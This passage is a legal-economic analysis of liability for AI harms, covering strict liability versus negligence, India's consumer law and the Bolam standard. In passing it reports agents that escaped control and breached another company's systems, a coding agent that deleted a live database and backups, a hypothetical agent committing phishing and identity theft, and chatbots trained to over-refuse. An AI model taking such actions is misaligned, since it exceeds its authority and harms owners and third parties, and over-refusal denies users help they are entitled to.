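Together, these claims imply that a careful developer pays nothing for the residual risk, so it has no financial reason to consider that risk when deciding what to release. Weil concludes that courts should hold frontier developers strictly liable, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A company that expects to pay may hold a model back until the safeguards improve. This is Shavell's 1980 result, applied to an activity where *p*(*x*\*)*h* may be very large.

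### Can a court find the release itself careless?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the van der Merwe paper, disputes the claim about courts. He argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a court can find a company negligent for doing something at all if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket on a particular ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

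Ramakrishnan also argues that the line between care and activity depends on how the decision is described, a point Gilles made in a 1992 article. Releasing a dangerous model can be described as releasing too much, which is a matter of activity, or as taking too little care in developing and releasing models. A jury is unlikely to worry about the difference. Under California's standard instructions, jurors simply decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

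The worked case supports this if we treat turning away the fourth group of patients as a precaution and apply the Hand formula. The burden is the $6 value of the consultation minus the $3 the hospital saves on precautions, or $3. The expected harm avoided is $4, so serving those patients is negligent. For the third group, the burden is $5 and the harm avoided is still $4, so serving them is not negligent. The hospital would have to stop after three groups, as under strict liability. Weil's claim is therefore logically wrong, because negligence can in principle control activity as well as care.

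In practice the court would need to know what the consultations were worth to each group of patients, which the hospital itself might not know. Shavell's 2005 survey suggests this difficulty as a possible reason why courts define negligence in terms of care alone. A court that looked at the assistant as a whole would find that it produced $50 million of value at a total cost of $35 million, and would approve its use for all five groups. The Pennsylvania test would not help either, since the assistant is useful to some patients.

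Ramakrishnan's reply works best for large, discrete decisions, such as releasing a new model or giving its agents access to the internet. A company makes few of these decisions and usually documents them, and a court can ask whether each was worth the risk. The reply works poorly for the many small decisions that determine how much people use an ordinary AI tool, and for what. This is a problem for Weil, who mainly worries about frontier releases, where the reply works best.

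It is uncertain how courts would treat the release of an AI model. Ramakrishnan accepts that they sometimes dismiss claims about activity as a matter of law, partly out of deference to social norms. For example, hardly any judge would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, even if the view was not worth the extra danger to pedestrians. But Ramakrishnan thinks society accepts such choices by drivers and does not similarly accept the release of a model that may behave dangerously in unpredictable ways.

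Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks the impossibility defence would invite punitive damages, which is plausible, because a company that says it could not control its model has more or less admitted that it should not have released it. But the cases don't show that juries would reject the reasonable-precautions defence, which fits Weil's prediction quite well. If a jury accepts that the safeguards were reasonable and stops there, the victim bears the remaining risk.

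### How much risk does due care leave?

Weil's other claim, that serious risk remains after every reasonable precaution, has wide support among people who want strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that published a model strict liability bill in July, compares frontier AI with blasting and handling toxic chemicals, and says the risk is high even with safeguards. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, points out that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

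The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence for Weil's argument than it first appears, because the argument needs an accident at a company that did everything a court could reasonably have asked. Porcaro presents the breach as a perfect example of a risk that companies can't fully remove, but also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If that is true, OpenAI failed to take due care, and an ordinary negligence claim could deal with the breach.

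It also matters whether limits on release count as precautions. A developer can release a model in stages, or give its most dangerous capabilities only to people it trusts. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic first gave a powerful model to a limited group, including organizations that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Such limits remove some of the risk that would remain after better training and testing. Much of what Weil calls unavoidable risk can therefore be avoided by deploying more slowly or narrowly. Whether a court would require that is again the question about releases.

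Some residual risk surely remains, and for the most capable models it is probably large enough to matter. But nobody has a good estimate of its size. This is one reason to favour strict liability, which leaves the estimate to the developer.

### Benefits that go to other people

Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it does but collects only some of the benefits it creates, because no liability rule pays it for the rest. It will therefore deploy too little AI. Ramakrishnan regards this as a powerful general objection to strict liability.

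Suppose each of the hospital's consultations is also worth $2 to people other than the patient, perhaps because it keeps infectious people out of waiting rooms. The fourth group is then worth $8 per consultation to society, more than the $7 cost, and the fifth is worth $6, so the hospital should serve four groups. Strict liability still leads it to serve three, and negligence still leads it to serve five. Either mistake costs $1 million. If the benefit to others is greater than $2, negligence does better than strict liability. At $4, negligence leads the hospital to serve the right number of groups, because the benefit it can't collect equals the harm it doesn't pay for.

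In general, if each use of an AI system brings an outside benefit of *e*, the right stopping point is

*b*′(*z*) + *e* = *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*.

Under negligence, the company stops expanding deployment where *b*′(*z*) = *x*\*, which is the socially optimal level if the AI system's outside benefits, *e*, equal its residual risk, *p*(*x*\*)*h*. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether those benefits are closer to zero or to the residual risk.

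Weil argues that AI developers and their customers will keep going at roughly the same pace if the benefits outweigh the risks, because customers will pay higher prices. An English judge argued similarly in 1880 that the public is better off without a dangerous machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does. This argument holds if the people who benefit are the people who pay. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as a counterexample. They protect people who never buy them, and liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market.

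Weil and Shavell would both keep strict liability and subsidize the outside benefits. In the worked case, a subsidy of $2 per consultation would lead the hospital to serve four groups. A lump-sum grant of the same total value would change nothing, because the fourth group would still cost the hospital more than it brought in. Ramakrishnan makes this point about AI models, arguing that even a generously subsidized developer has a reason to stop its model from giving any answer that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it's hard to see who could run such a scheme.

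In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. Most have good reasons, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer is liable whenever that happens, it will train the model to refuse too often. If it is liable only when giving the information was unjustified, it has a reason to answer when answering is justified. Strict liability could also lead a developer to sell to businesses rather than consumers, because consumer chatbots will inevitably reach people with mental illnesses.

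People who ask a chatbot about medicine benefit from the answers themselves, so the benefit isn't external like a vaccine's. But they pay a flat subscription or nothing, so the developer earns almost nothing extra from answering one more medical question, while taking on all of the liability. It would lose customers by refusing only if people noticed and moved to a chatbot that answered. An AI company that charged for each diagnosis, as a hospital might, would have a better reason to keep answering.

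Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest against strict liability for everything people do with a model. In one of Ramakrishnan's hypotheticals, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency. Making the developer pay for the theft would be absurd, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would agree. The objection is much weaker for a breach like Hugging Face's. OpenAI could probably have got most of the benefits of its test without letting the agents reach other companies' systems, so making it pay for the damage would discourage little useful activity.

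### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already have a limited form of strict liability that could cover AI. It applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which Porcaro calls ultrahazardous. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and is not "one of common usage".

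The danger requirement matches the economics, since strict liability offers the most where a lot of risk remains after due care. Shavell's 2018 article criticizes the other requirement, that the activity be uncommon. A court may impose strict liability if one person in a town does something very dangerous, but may not if many people do it, as with driving, even though the total harm is greater. Shavell found no other country with this rule, and traces it to advisers on the first *Restatement* in 1938, who seem to have made it up.

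Training a frontier model looks uncommon because only a handful of companies can afford it, but a court could also consider how many people the activity reaches. A single company that pipes gas to a whole town may count as carrying on a common activity because its pipes are everywhere, and a court could say the same about a chatbot that half the town uses. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make the "uncommon" label harder to defend. AI companies might then escape strict liability just as the danger became widespread, which is the outcome Shavell objects to.

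Developers have other defences. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. This would help a company that publishes a model for others to run, but would help much less in a case like Hugging Face's, where OpenAI was running the agents itself. Porcaro also notes that the doctrine has traditionally dealt with physical injury and property damage, so a court would have to stretch it to cover stolen data.

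Legislatures could remove these obstacles, but they would still have to define which AI is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan lists three increasingly worrying abilities: finding flaws in simple code, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and carrying out a long cyberattack without human help. The last seems to qualify and the first does not. The only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the risks against the reasons for taking them, as courts already do in negligence cases. Defenders also use these abilities, so a release that looks reckless today may be worthwhile once attackers have similar tools. This gives good reason to doubt that the label "abnormally dangerous" can cover frontier AI for long, though blasting is also useful and courts still apply strict liability to it.

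In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes replacing lawsuits over certain AI injuries with a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, but leaving financial and legal AI to existing rules. This avoids applying one liability system to technologies with very different risks.

A narrower option is to make developers pay when their AI does something that would clearly be wrong if a person did it. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill along these lines. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. If the user neither intended nor could have foreseen this, the developer would be liable, and the victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer had missed.

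Ramakrishnan reaches a similar result while keeping the negligence standard. If a model clearly malfunctions or does something resembling a crime, the victim could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness, or the developer could have to prove that it had been careful.

The two proposals differ only where the developer can show that it took proper care, which should be difficult after its agent has stolen someone's identity. Under either proposal, a developer would expect to pay for most such thefts and would have to factor that cost into how many agents it runs and what it lets them do. Neither would do much about the triage assistant, whose 40 missed emergencies per million consultations would mostly come from plausible advice that turned out to be wrong.

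## Consumer-service liability: "deficiency in service" in India

If a hospital's AI triage assistant wrongly told a man in India to rest at home, he would probably take the hospital to a consumer commission. Indian patients have brought "deficiency in service" claims against doctors for three decades, and the same law covers much of the AI that people pay for. But it gives no remedy to many of the people AI might harm.

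### Who can complain, and about what

Section 2(11) of *The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2019) defines a deficiency as any "fault, imperfection, shortcoming or inadequacy" in how a provider performs a service, judged against what a law requires or what the provider has undertaken to do. This includes negligence and deliberately withholding relevant information.

Section 2(42) covers services "of any description" but excludes free services and work under a contract of personal service, which is roughly what an employer has with a member of staff. Nyaaya's *Can patients use the Consumer Protection Act against their doctors?* (2026), an explainer for the Indian public, gives the example of a doctor whom a patient employs full time.

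A consumer is someone who pays or promises to pay for goods or services, or who benefits from them with the buyer's approval. This includes a patient whose insurer or employer pays the bill, but not a company that buys for a commercial purpose. The Act makes an exception for people who use goods solely to earn a living through self-employment. Because the exception mentions only goods, it may not cover a freelance programmer who subscribes to an AI coding service.

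These definitions leave out strangers. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi has bought nothing and isn't a beneficiary of the ride. Hugging Face would be excluded both as a stranger to OpenAI and as a business. A law that protects only customers therefore doesn't cover the people whom companies face the least market pressure to protect.

The 2019 Act also introduced a chapter on product liability, sections 82 to 87, with separate grounds for three kinds of company:

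| Role | Grounds for liability |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A manufacturing defect, a defective design, a departure from specifications, a broken express warranty, or inadequate instructions or warnings |
| Product service provider | A faulty or inadequate service, an act, omission or negligence that caused harm, withheld information, inadequate warnings, or a broken warranty or contract |
| Seller | Substantial control over design or testing, a modification that helped cause the harm, a broken warranty of its own, a manufacturer whom the victim cannot identify or reach under Indian law, or a lack of reasonable care in inspecting or maintaining the product or passing on warnings |

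The product liability chapter leaves unclear how strict a manufacturer's liability is. Section 84(2) makes a manufacturer liable for a broken express warranty even if it proves it was not negligent in making the warranty. The chapter has no equivalent provision for defective designs and no test for when a design is defective. A commission could hold a developer liable for a dangerous design however careful the developer was, or it could ask whether a safer design was worth the cost, which would be close to a negligence test.

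The Act's general definition of a defect gives little guidance, because it compares goods with the standards set by law or contract and with the trader's own claims. India has no AI statute to set a standard, so the developer's claims may become the benchmark. A developer that advertises its model as safe for medical use would then take on more liability than one that promises nothing, even if their models are identical.

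### Doctors in, lawyers out

It was unclear for years whether the original consumer law of 1986 covered doctors. One high court held that paid treatment was a service, while the Madras High Court held that diagnosis and treatment were not, although paramedical services were. The Supreme Court settled the matter in November 1995, when Justice Agrawal (1995), in *Indian Medical Association vs V.P. Shantha & Ors*, rejected the argument that professions are too different from other occupations to provide a "service". Doctors answer to a medical council, but Agrawal thought this was "no solace" to people injured by their negligence.

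The ruling covers doctors and hospitals that charge for treatment, but not those that treat every patient free. According to Nyaaya, if a hospital charges only some patients, those it treats free can also claim. That rule might matter for chatbots.

Doctors then sought an exemption through Parliament. A 2018 bill listed healthcare among its examples of services, and the government deleted the word after doctors protested. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Exclusion Of 'Healthcare' From The Definition Of 'Service'*, a law firm's note, calls this a "delusional relief" because the list was never meant to be complete. The Bombay High Court and then the Supreme Court agreed, holding that the 2019 Act still covers doctors.

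Lawyers were more successful in avoiding the Act. The National Commission, the highest consumer tribunal, had relied on the 1995 ruling to bring them under it too. On 14 May 2024, in *Bar of Indian Lawyers v. D.K. Gandhi*, two Supreme Court judges reversed that decision. They held that the legal profession is unique and that a client hires an advocate under a contract of personal service, partly because the client has so much control over what the advocate does. They also thought Parliament had aimed the Act at unfair trade practices rather than professionals, and that the 1995 ruling on doctors "deserves to be revisited", as Saxena (2024) reported for ETV Bharat.

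The Supreme Court has since repeatedly declined to revisit the 1995 ruling. In November 2024 three judges disposed of the reference in a short order, *Bar of Indian Lawyers versus D.K. Gandhi & Anr*. They found the reference unnecessary because the case was about lawyers and the two judges had already decided it, and they left the position of other professions for a suitable case. The court also dismissed a review petition, as LiveLaw reports in *Supreme Court Refuses To Review Order Affirming Doctors' Liability*, and in September 2026 it dismissed the last-resort petition against the 1995 ruling. Shirish Deshpande, who chairs a Mumbai consumer group, told Lotlikar (2026), in *Supreme Court Upholds Consumer Law For Medical Services*, that this put a "final judicial seal" on the question.

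That may be slightly premature. In February 2026 the court agreed to examine a separate petition from the Association of Healthcare Providers (India) and one of its founders, Alexander Thomas, asking it to declare that the Act does not cover medical professionals (IANS's *SC issues notice on PIL to exclude doctors from Consumer Protection Act*). ThePrint reported that the petitioners argue doctors hold a position of trust at least equal to that of lawyers. The hearing was due on 6 April, according to Informist's *SC notice to govt on PIL to exclude doctors* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

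The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks. In the 2024 case, the lawyers argued that medicine has scientific standards for judging care and law has none, which is a reason to treat doctors differently. James, Nandimath and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking medical liability in India*, reply that patients, like clients, control what happens to them, because doctors need their consent. But a patient who agrees to an operation does not direct it. After three refusals in two years, the petition probably has poor prospects.

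The lawyers' exemption already gives AI companies a reason to sell legal tools through advocates. A company that sells AI legal advice to the public is not an advocate, so its customers can presumably complain to a consumer commission about deficient service. If it sells the same tool to advocates instead, their clients cannot take complaints about the advice to a commission, which reduces the company's exposure. Selling through advocates has some safety value, but only if they check the output. If the court ever exempted doctors, medical AI companies would have the same reason to sell through clinics.

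### Does the Act change the standard of care?

Consumer law is commonly seen as giving patients a cheaper and faster place to complain without asking any more of doctors, and for medical judgement this is largely right. Agrawal noted that patients could already sue doctors in contract or tort for failing to use reasonable skill and care. The judgment also accepts that professionals cannot be certain of success, so the law requires competence and reasonable care rather than results. This fits the Bolam test, and Deshpande says the Act does not penalise doctors merely for failing to cure a patient.

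The Act's definition of deficiency includes any "act of negligence or omission or commission" that causes loss or injury. Taken literally, an "act of commission" need not be careless, so a doctor might have to pay for any treatment that made a patient worse. The courts did not adopt this reading for doctors, but their reasons are about professionals, and an AI company is not a professional.

Suppose a company sells an AI symptom checker directly to patients, with the same costs and risks as the hospital's assistant. A consumer commission could require reasonable care, by analogy with doctors, or it could apply the literal wording. In the worked case, the company would take moderate precautions under either reading, but it would provide five million consultations under reasonable care and three million under the literal wording. No Indian court seems to have chosen between these readings for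 AI.

Even for hospitals, the Act goes further than ordinary negligence law. A hospital's own promises can set the standard. If its website promises that a nurse will check every doubtful case and no nurse does, the service is deficient even if no other hospital in the region employs such a nurse. A hospital that knows its AI assistant often misses heart attacks in younger women, and does not tell patients, may be withholding relevant information regardless of what other hospitals disclose.

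King Stubb & Kasiva quote a Supreme Court ruling, *Maharaja Agrasen Hospital*, under which a hospital is responsible for its doctors' negligence and must justify what they did or failed to do. The court reasoned that patients choose a hospital for its reputation and expect its management to take proper care. This reasoning seems to apply equally well to an AI triage assistant, although the ruling was about doctors.

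A hospital in that position would need to show why its assistant told a man with chest pains to rest, and the relevant records may belong to the developer. The hospital would therefore have good reason to insist on access to logs and test results before signing a contract. This incentive is useful because it doesn't require a commission to understand how the model works, though it does require commissions to demand an explanation when software gives the advice.

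### Speed, cost and the evidence

Consumer commissions operate at district, state and national level. Section 38(7) requires them to decide a complaint within 90 days after the other side receives notice, unless goods need testing. James and colleagues are sceptical of the system but accept that commissions are cheaper and relatively quicker than the civil courts. According to Nyaaya, civil suits often take more than a decade.

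The Act also lets commissions enforce their orders as a civil court would, and anyone who disobeys an order faces between a month and three years in prison, a fine, or both. A hospital appealing from the National Commission to the Supreme Court must first deposit half the award. Patients have two years to complain, which could be too short for those who discover much later that the assistant's advice was wrong, though a commission can accept late complaints for good reason.

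Cases can take much longer than the statute's 90-day limit. The appeals in the *D.K. Gandhi* case have 2009 case numbers, and the Supreme Court disposed of them in November 2024. That dispute raised a question of principle for an entire profession, so most complaints will finish much sooner, but it shows that a well-funded defendant can keep a case going for years.

A count of medical complaints, with success rates and times to judgment, would be better evidence. Nyaaya says, without giving a source, that India has nearly 52 lakh (5.2 million) cases of alleged medical negligence each year, 27% of them in surgery and 21% in obstetrics and gynaecology. That is more than 14,000 a day, which seems more like an estimate of injuries than a count of legal claims, so the figure should not be used to show that Indian doctors face heavy litigation.

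James and colleagues assert that litigation against doctors under the Act has increased markedly, but give no figures. The works they cite on the trend include a law firm's web page and a 2024 article, co-written by James, with an urgent call for comprehensive data in its title. Neither they nor Nyaaya reports how often patients win or how long commissions take.

Individual awards can be large. A district commission ordered a hospital and a cardiologist in Kakinada, in south-eastern India, to pay ₹99 lakh, or roughly $100,000 (LiveLaw's *Medical Negligence* (2026)), which happens to match the harm from a missed emergency in the worked case. But newspapers and legal websites tend to report the largest awards, so this one is weak evidence of what a hospital should expect to pay on average.

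Critics of the Act also say it makes doctors practise defensive medicine, meaning tests, referrals and refusals that protect the doctor more than the patient. James and colleagues call the practice widespread and blame the burden of litigation. They cite two articles on defensive medicine in India but report no measurements from them. Their commentary declares no conflict of interest, although Alexander Thomas, who co-wrote it, later petitioned the Supreme Court to exempt doctors.

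Surveys of doctors could show how many say they order extra tests out of fear, but could not easily show that consumer law is the cause, because Indian doctors also face civil suits, professional discipline and prosecution for negligence that causes a death. Doctors who dislike the Act also have a reason to blame it. A more convincing study would compare similar doctors who differ in their exposure to the Act, such as those at hospitals that treat everybody free and those at hospitals that charge, though differences in the hospitals' budgets and patients would complicate the comparison.

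The mechanism behind defensive medicine is still plausible, and it would apply to AI. A hospital that expects complaints about missed emergencies can set its triage assistant to send more people in. Each unnecessary visit takes the patient's time and money, but the patient is unlikely to notice that it was unnecessary, let alone complain. A private hospital also earns money from the visit. Consumer liability might therefore reduce missed heart attacks partly by increasing unnecessary visits, and a count of missed emergencies would show only the benefit.

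### Fitting AI into the Act

The working paper by Kumar and colleagues, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is the most direct attempt to apply the Act to AI. It sorts AI harms into three types and suggests which parts of the Act might cover them. The table below compares their examples with the Act's limits.

| Example | Grounds that Kumar and colleagues suggest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
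| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Personal injury, illness or death, and the mental distress that accompanies them | The user may have paid nothing |
| A company's chatbot misstates its refund policy | Deficiency in service | Little, if the customer bought something from the company |
| A coding agent wipes a database | Deficiency in service, damage to property | The owner is usually a business |
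| A self-driving car overrides its user's instructions | Deficiency in service, personal injury, damage to property | The Act covers the user but not a pedestrian |

The database example is based on a real case. ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) identifies the victim as PocketOS, a software start-up. In April its founder said that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Under Indian law PocketOS would almost certainly count as a commercial buyer, so it could not complain to a consumer commission. The Act's product liability chapter would not help either, because its definition of harm excludes commercial and economic loss.

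Kumar and colleagues then try to match the Act's three roles to the AI supply chain. Developers and companies that supply training data could be manufacturers. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use) might be a seller, a service provider or both. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Act technically seems to cover everybody in the chain, but worry that applying it requires a court to tell the roles apart.

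A more basic problem is that software may not be a "product" under the Act. Kumar and colleagues quote the definition in section 2(33) but omit the statement that a product "may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state". Software is none of these. A claimant could reply that "may be" introduces examples rather than a requirement, and that the Act's definition of e-commerce mentions "digital products". Both arguments are reasonable, but a developer's lawyers would contest them. If they won, the product liability chapter would not apply to a company that supplies only a model.

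The role of "product service provider" is also narrower than it sounds. The Act's phrase, "any service in respect of such product", more naturally describes someone who installs or repairs a product than a company that provides services using one, which is how Kumar and colleagues describe the role. A hospital uses software to treat patients and does not service the software. The hospital is also unlikely to be a seller, because the Act excludes providers of professional services for whom the product is only incidental. The patient's claim against the hospital would then rest on ordinary deficiency in service, which doesn't require a product.

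If a commission accepts that the triage model is a product, the patient who typed in the symptoms arguably counts as a consumer of it, because they used it with the buyer's approval. This is harder to argue for a patient whose scan an AI system reads without their knowledge. The developer also has several defences to a failure-to-warn claim. It is not liable if it sold the model as a component and gave the necessary warnings to the company that bought it, and the harm came from the finished product. A similar defence applies to products that may legally be used only by experts or under their supervision, if the developer took reasonable steps to warn the experts.

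A developer can therefore protect itself from this kind of claim by telling the hospital in writing that the model sometimes misses emergencies. The warning might help, since the hospital can have a nurse check unclear cases. But this ground of liability then gives the developer no reason to make the model miss fewer emergencies. That incentive would have to come from the claim for defective design.

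Design claims can be hard to prove. Kumar and colleagues point out that many AI failures come from general design choices rather than a discrete fault, and that it is difficult to show that a chatbot's replies caused someone to harm themselves. They see a possible model in a California jury's March 2026 finding that Meta and Google were liable for designing addictive platforms, but caution that Indian consumer law focuses on contracts and performance.

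Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts reflects the commissions' limited technical capacity and consumers' lack of awareness. Litigation over the use of people's names and likenesses is frequent, though. Their paper does not describe a search of the commissions' decisions, so a few cases may exist. Patients may also have complained about a missed diagnosis without knowing that software contributed to it, so the records would show an ordinary dispute with a hospital. Lawyers may have told some of the people with the clearest grievances, such as users of free chatbots, that the Act does not cover them.

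### The paid assistant and the free chatbot

If the hospital charges for a triage consultation, the patient with the heart attack is a consumer and the hospital is the obvious defendant. The patient would have to show that the hospital's service fell short of reasonable care or of its own promises, and the hospital might have to explain what went wrong. This gives the hospital a reason to take the precautions it controls, but a claim against the developer is much less certain.

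The hospital could instead offer triage free and earn its money from the patients who come in for treatment. The people whom the assistant wrongly told to stay at home would then have paid nothing. They might rely on the rule for hospitals that treat some patients free and charge others, since the hospital does charge for treatment. The hospital would answer that it gives triage free to everybody. The outcome is hard to predict, and a hospital that expected to win would have a legal reason to stop charging for its riskiest service.

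Free chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. The National Consumer Helpline, a government service, says that people who get services free are not consumers. A user might argue that handing over data or looking at advertisements counts as payment, but the Act requires a "consideration" that somebody has paid or promised, and does not define the word. The rule for hospitals gives users a better argument, because many chatbots have paying subscribers whose fees help cover the cost of running the model for everybody, much as paying patients support a hospital's free beds. Nobody seems to have tried this argument before a commission.

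If the argument fails, free users can still sue for negligence in the civil courts, with the costs and delays that consumer law was meant to avoid. The exclusion would matter less if a developer gave subscribers and free users the same model, since improving it for one group improves it for the other, and more if subscribers got a better model with more safeguards. The exclusion also favours giving AI away over selling it, which increases the number of users while reducing the developer's liability to each.

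### Graded liability

The government does not plan to fix these gaps with a dedicated statute. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released on 5 November 2025, say that India does not need a separate AI law for now. ThePrint lists the Consumer Protection Act among the existing laws the guidelines rely on, along with information technology and data protection laws. The guidelines also recommend a "graded liability regime" and more transparency about each party's role in the AI supply chain.

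Kumar and colleagues suggest that product liability may already put this idea into law, since it gives each party in the chain its own duties. That reading seems generous, because the Act has no scale for dividing damages among them. The effect on safety would also depend on what "graded" means. If liability rose with the danger of a model, developers would have a reason to be cautious about deploying the most dangerous ones. If liability fell whenever a developer could show that it had followed good practice, the result would be closer to negligence, and victims would bear more of the residual risk.

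For now, the more practical proposals are about enforcement. Kumar and colleagues want India's AI Safety Institute to build the commissions' technical capacity, and they want the national regulator, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, to tell people about their rights. The regulator has already banned some "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users, and recently took action over misleading advertisements and default settings. Unlike a commission deciding a compensation claim, it can act before anybody is hurt. Kumar and colleagues suggest revisiting the dark-pattern rules as companies put AI into advertising, pricing and chatbots.

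## Professional negligence: the profession sets the standard

Patients who complain to an Indian consumer commission about a doctor's judgement usually have to show that the doctor was negligent, as they would in a civil court. Whether a doctor was negligent depends mainly on what other doctors do. A profession's usual practice therefore influences when its members start using AI and when ignoring it becomes a legal risk.

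### A standard set by peers

In 1954 John Bolam suffered severe hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy at an English psychiatric hospital. The doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or asked staff to hold him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. According to *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, many believed restraint could make fractures more likely. The judge told the jury that the usual test of negligence, what an ordinary person would do, does not suit work that needs special skill. A doctor has to show the skill of an ordinary competent doctor, and does so by following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

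In ordinary negligence, by contrast, a court can find a whole trade negligent, as Judge Hand did with the tugboats. Under the Bolam test, a hospital that takes no precautions with its AI triage assistant could still win if responsible doctors elsewhere ran their assistants the same way. The court would hear experts describe what those doctors do, and might never learn how many emergencies the assistant misses.

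The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited the test in *Bolitho* (1997). A two-year-old boy with croup twice had trouble breathing, and no doctor came. His airway then closed, causing a cardiac arrest and brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come. But the doctor responsible said that if she had come, she would not have put a tube down his throat, the step that would have saved him, and an expert supported that choice. The Lords held that a judge may reject professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. They found that this opinion could, so the family lost. They also thought that in the vast majority of cases the support of distinguished experts would show that a practice was reasonable.

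Jones (2002), an anaesthetist and barrister, thinks in *Case analysis* that the case was decided on the wrong question. Jones would have asked whether the hospital had a safe system for a child whose airway might close, such as a bed in intensive care with a doctor on hand. The same problem could arise with AI triage. The Bolam test works best for one decision by one clinician, but the most important precautions, such as testing the assistant and having enough nurses to check unclear cases, are decisions about a system.

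India's leading case is the Supreme Court of India's *Jacob Mathew v. State of Punjab* (2005), which began as a criminal prosecution. A patient in Ludhiana was struggling to breathe, staff brought an empty oxygen cylinder, and the patient died before they could get another one working. The court quashed the charges against the doctor because criminal negligence has to be gross. It also held that the Bolam test applies in India, and its summary of the civil standard includes several points that matter for AI:

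- A doctor who follows an accepted practice is not negligent merely because a better one was available.
- A court must judge the doctor by what people knew at the time of treatment, even if they know more by the trial.
- A doctor is not negligent for failing to use equipment that was not generally available.

All of these protect a doctor who ignores a new AI tool. The protection has limits, since the court also quoted an English judge's view that professionals should not know less about new developments than their ordinary colleagues do.

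The Supreme Court of India also distinguished professional negligence from "occupational negligence". The empty cylinder suggests where the boundary might lie, because keeping cylinders full takes no medical judgement. The court thought the hospital might be liable in civil law for this failure, but left the question open. Installing an update to the triage assistant takes no medical judgement either, nor does making sure that its urgent messages reach a nurse. A court could reasonably judge those tasks by ordinary care and keep the Bolam test for clinical questions, such as how doubtful a case must be before a nurse reviews it. Hospitals would then have a stronger incentive to take routine precautions than clinical ones.

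Some American states judge a doctor by what a reasonable doctor would have done, and others by whether the doctor followed professional custom. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the customary standard penalizes only departures from established practice. If a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school meets the standard.

Courts give the profession less say over what doctors must tell patients. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (Tan, 2024) describes how the same court then held in *McCulloch* (2023) that the Bolam test still decides which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to mention. A British patient might therefore have a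 right to know that the triage assistant misses some heart attacks, but the hospital could leave out the option of being assessed by a nurse if a responsible body of doctors would do the same. Singapore's highest court appears to judge the disclosure of both risks and alternatives from the patient's perspective.

### Before AI is customary

In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that judging people by custom taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy conventional technology. In the worked case, suppose the hospital now has nurses triage patients by telephone, as other hospitals do, and is considering switching to the AI assistant with moderate precautions. Both methods would cost $3 per consultation, but the nurses miss 6 emergencies per 100,000 consultations and the assistant misses 4.

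| Method | Expected harm | Total cost | Hospital's bill while nurses are the custom | Hospital's bill once the assistant is the custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | $6 | $9 | $3 | $9 |
| AI assistant | $4 | $7 | $7 | $3 |

The assistant always costs $2 less than the nurses in total, counting mistakes. But while using nurses is the custom, the hospital saves $4 by keeping them, because it pays nothing for their mistakes and would pay for all of the assistant's. Under strict liability it would pay $9 with nurses and $7 with the assistant, so it would switch immediately.

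A patient also has to prove that customary care would have prevented the harm, but this mostly doesn't protect a hospital whose assistant makes fewer mistakes than its nurses. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 consultations are emergencies and the nurses catch 994. Unless the assistant and the nurses tend to miss the same patients, a nurse would almost certainly have caught any patient the assistant missed, and that patient can sue. The hospital gets no credit for the patients whom the assistant caught and a nurse would have missed, because they have no reason to complain.

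In the table, a court is certain to condemn the unusual method. If the hospital instead thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would find nurse-only triage out of date, that risk costs it 60 cents per consultation. It will adopt the assistant once the chance of a court condemning the assistant falls below 15%, since 15% of $4 is also 60 cents. Trials and professional guidelines can therefore speed up adoption by making the new method easier to defend, even if the hospital learns nothing new from them about how well the assistant works.

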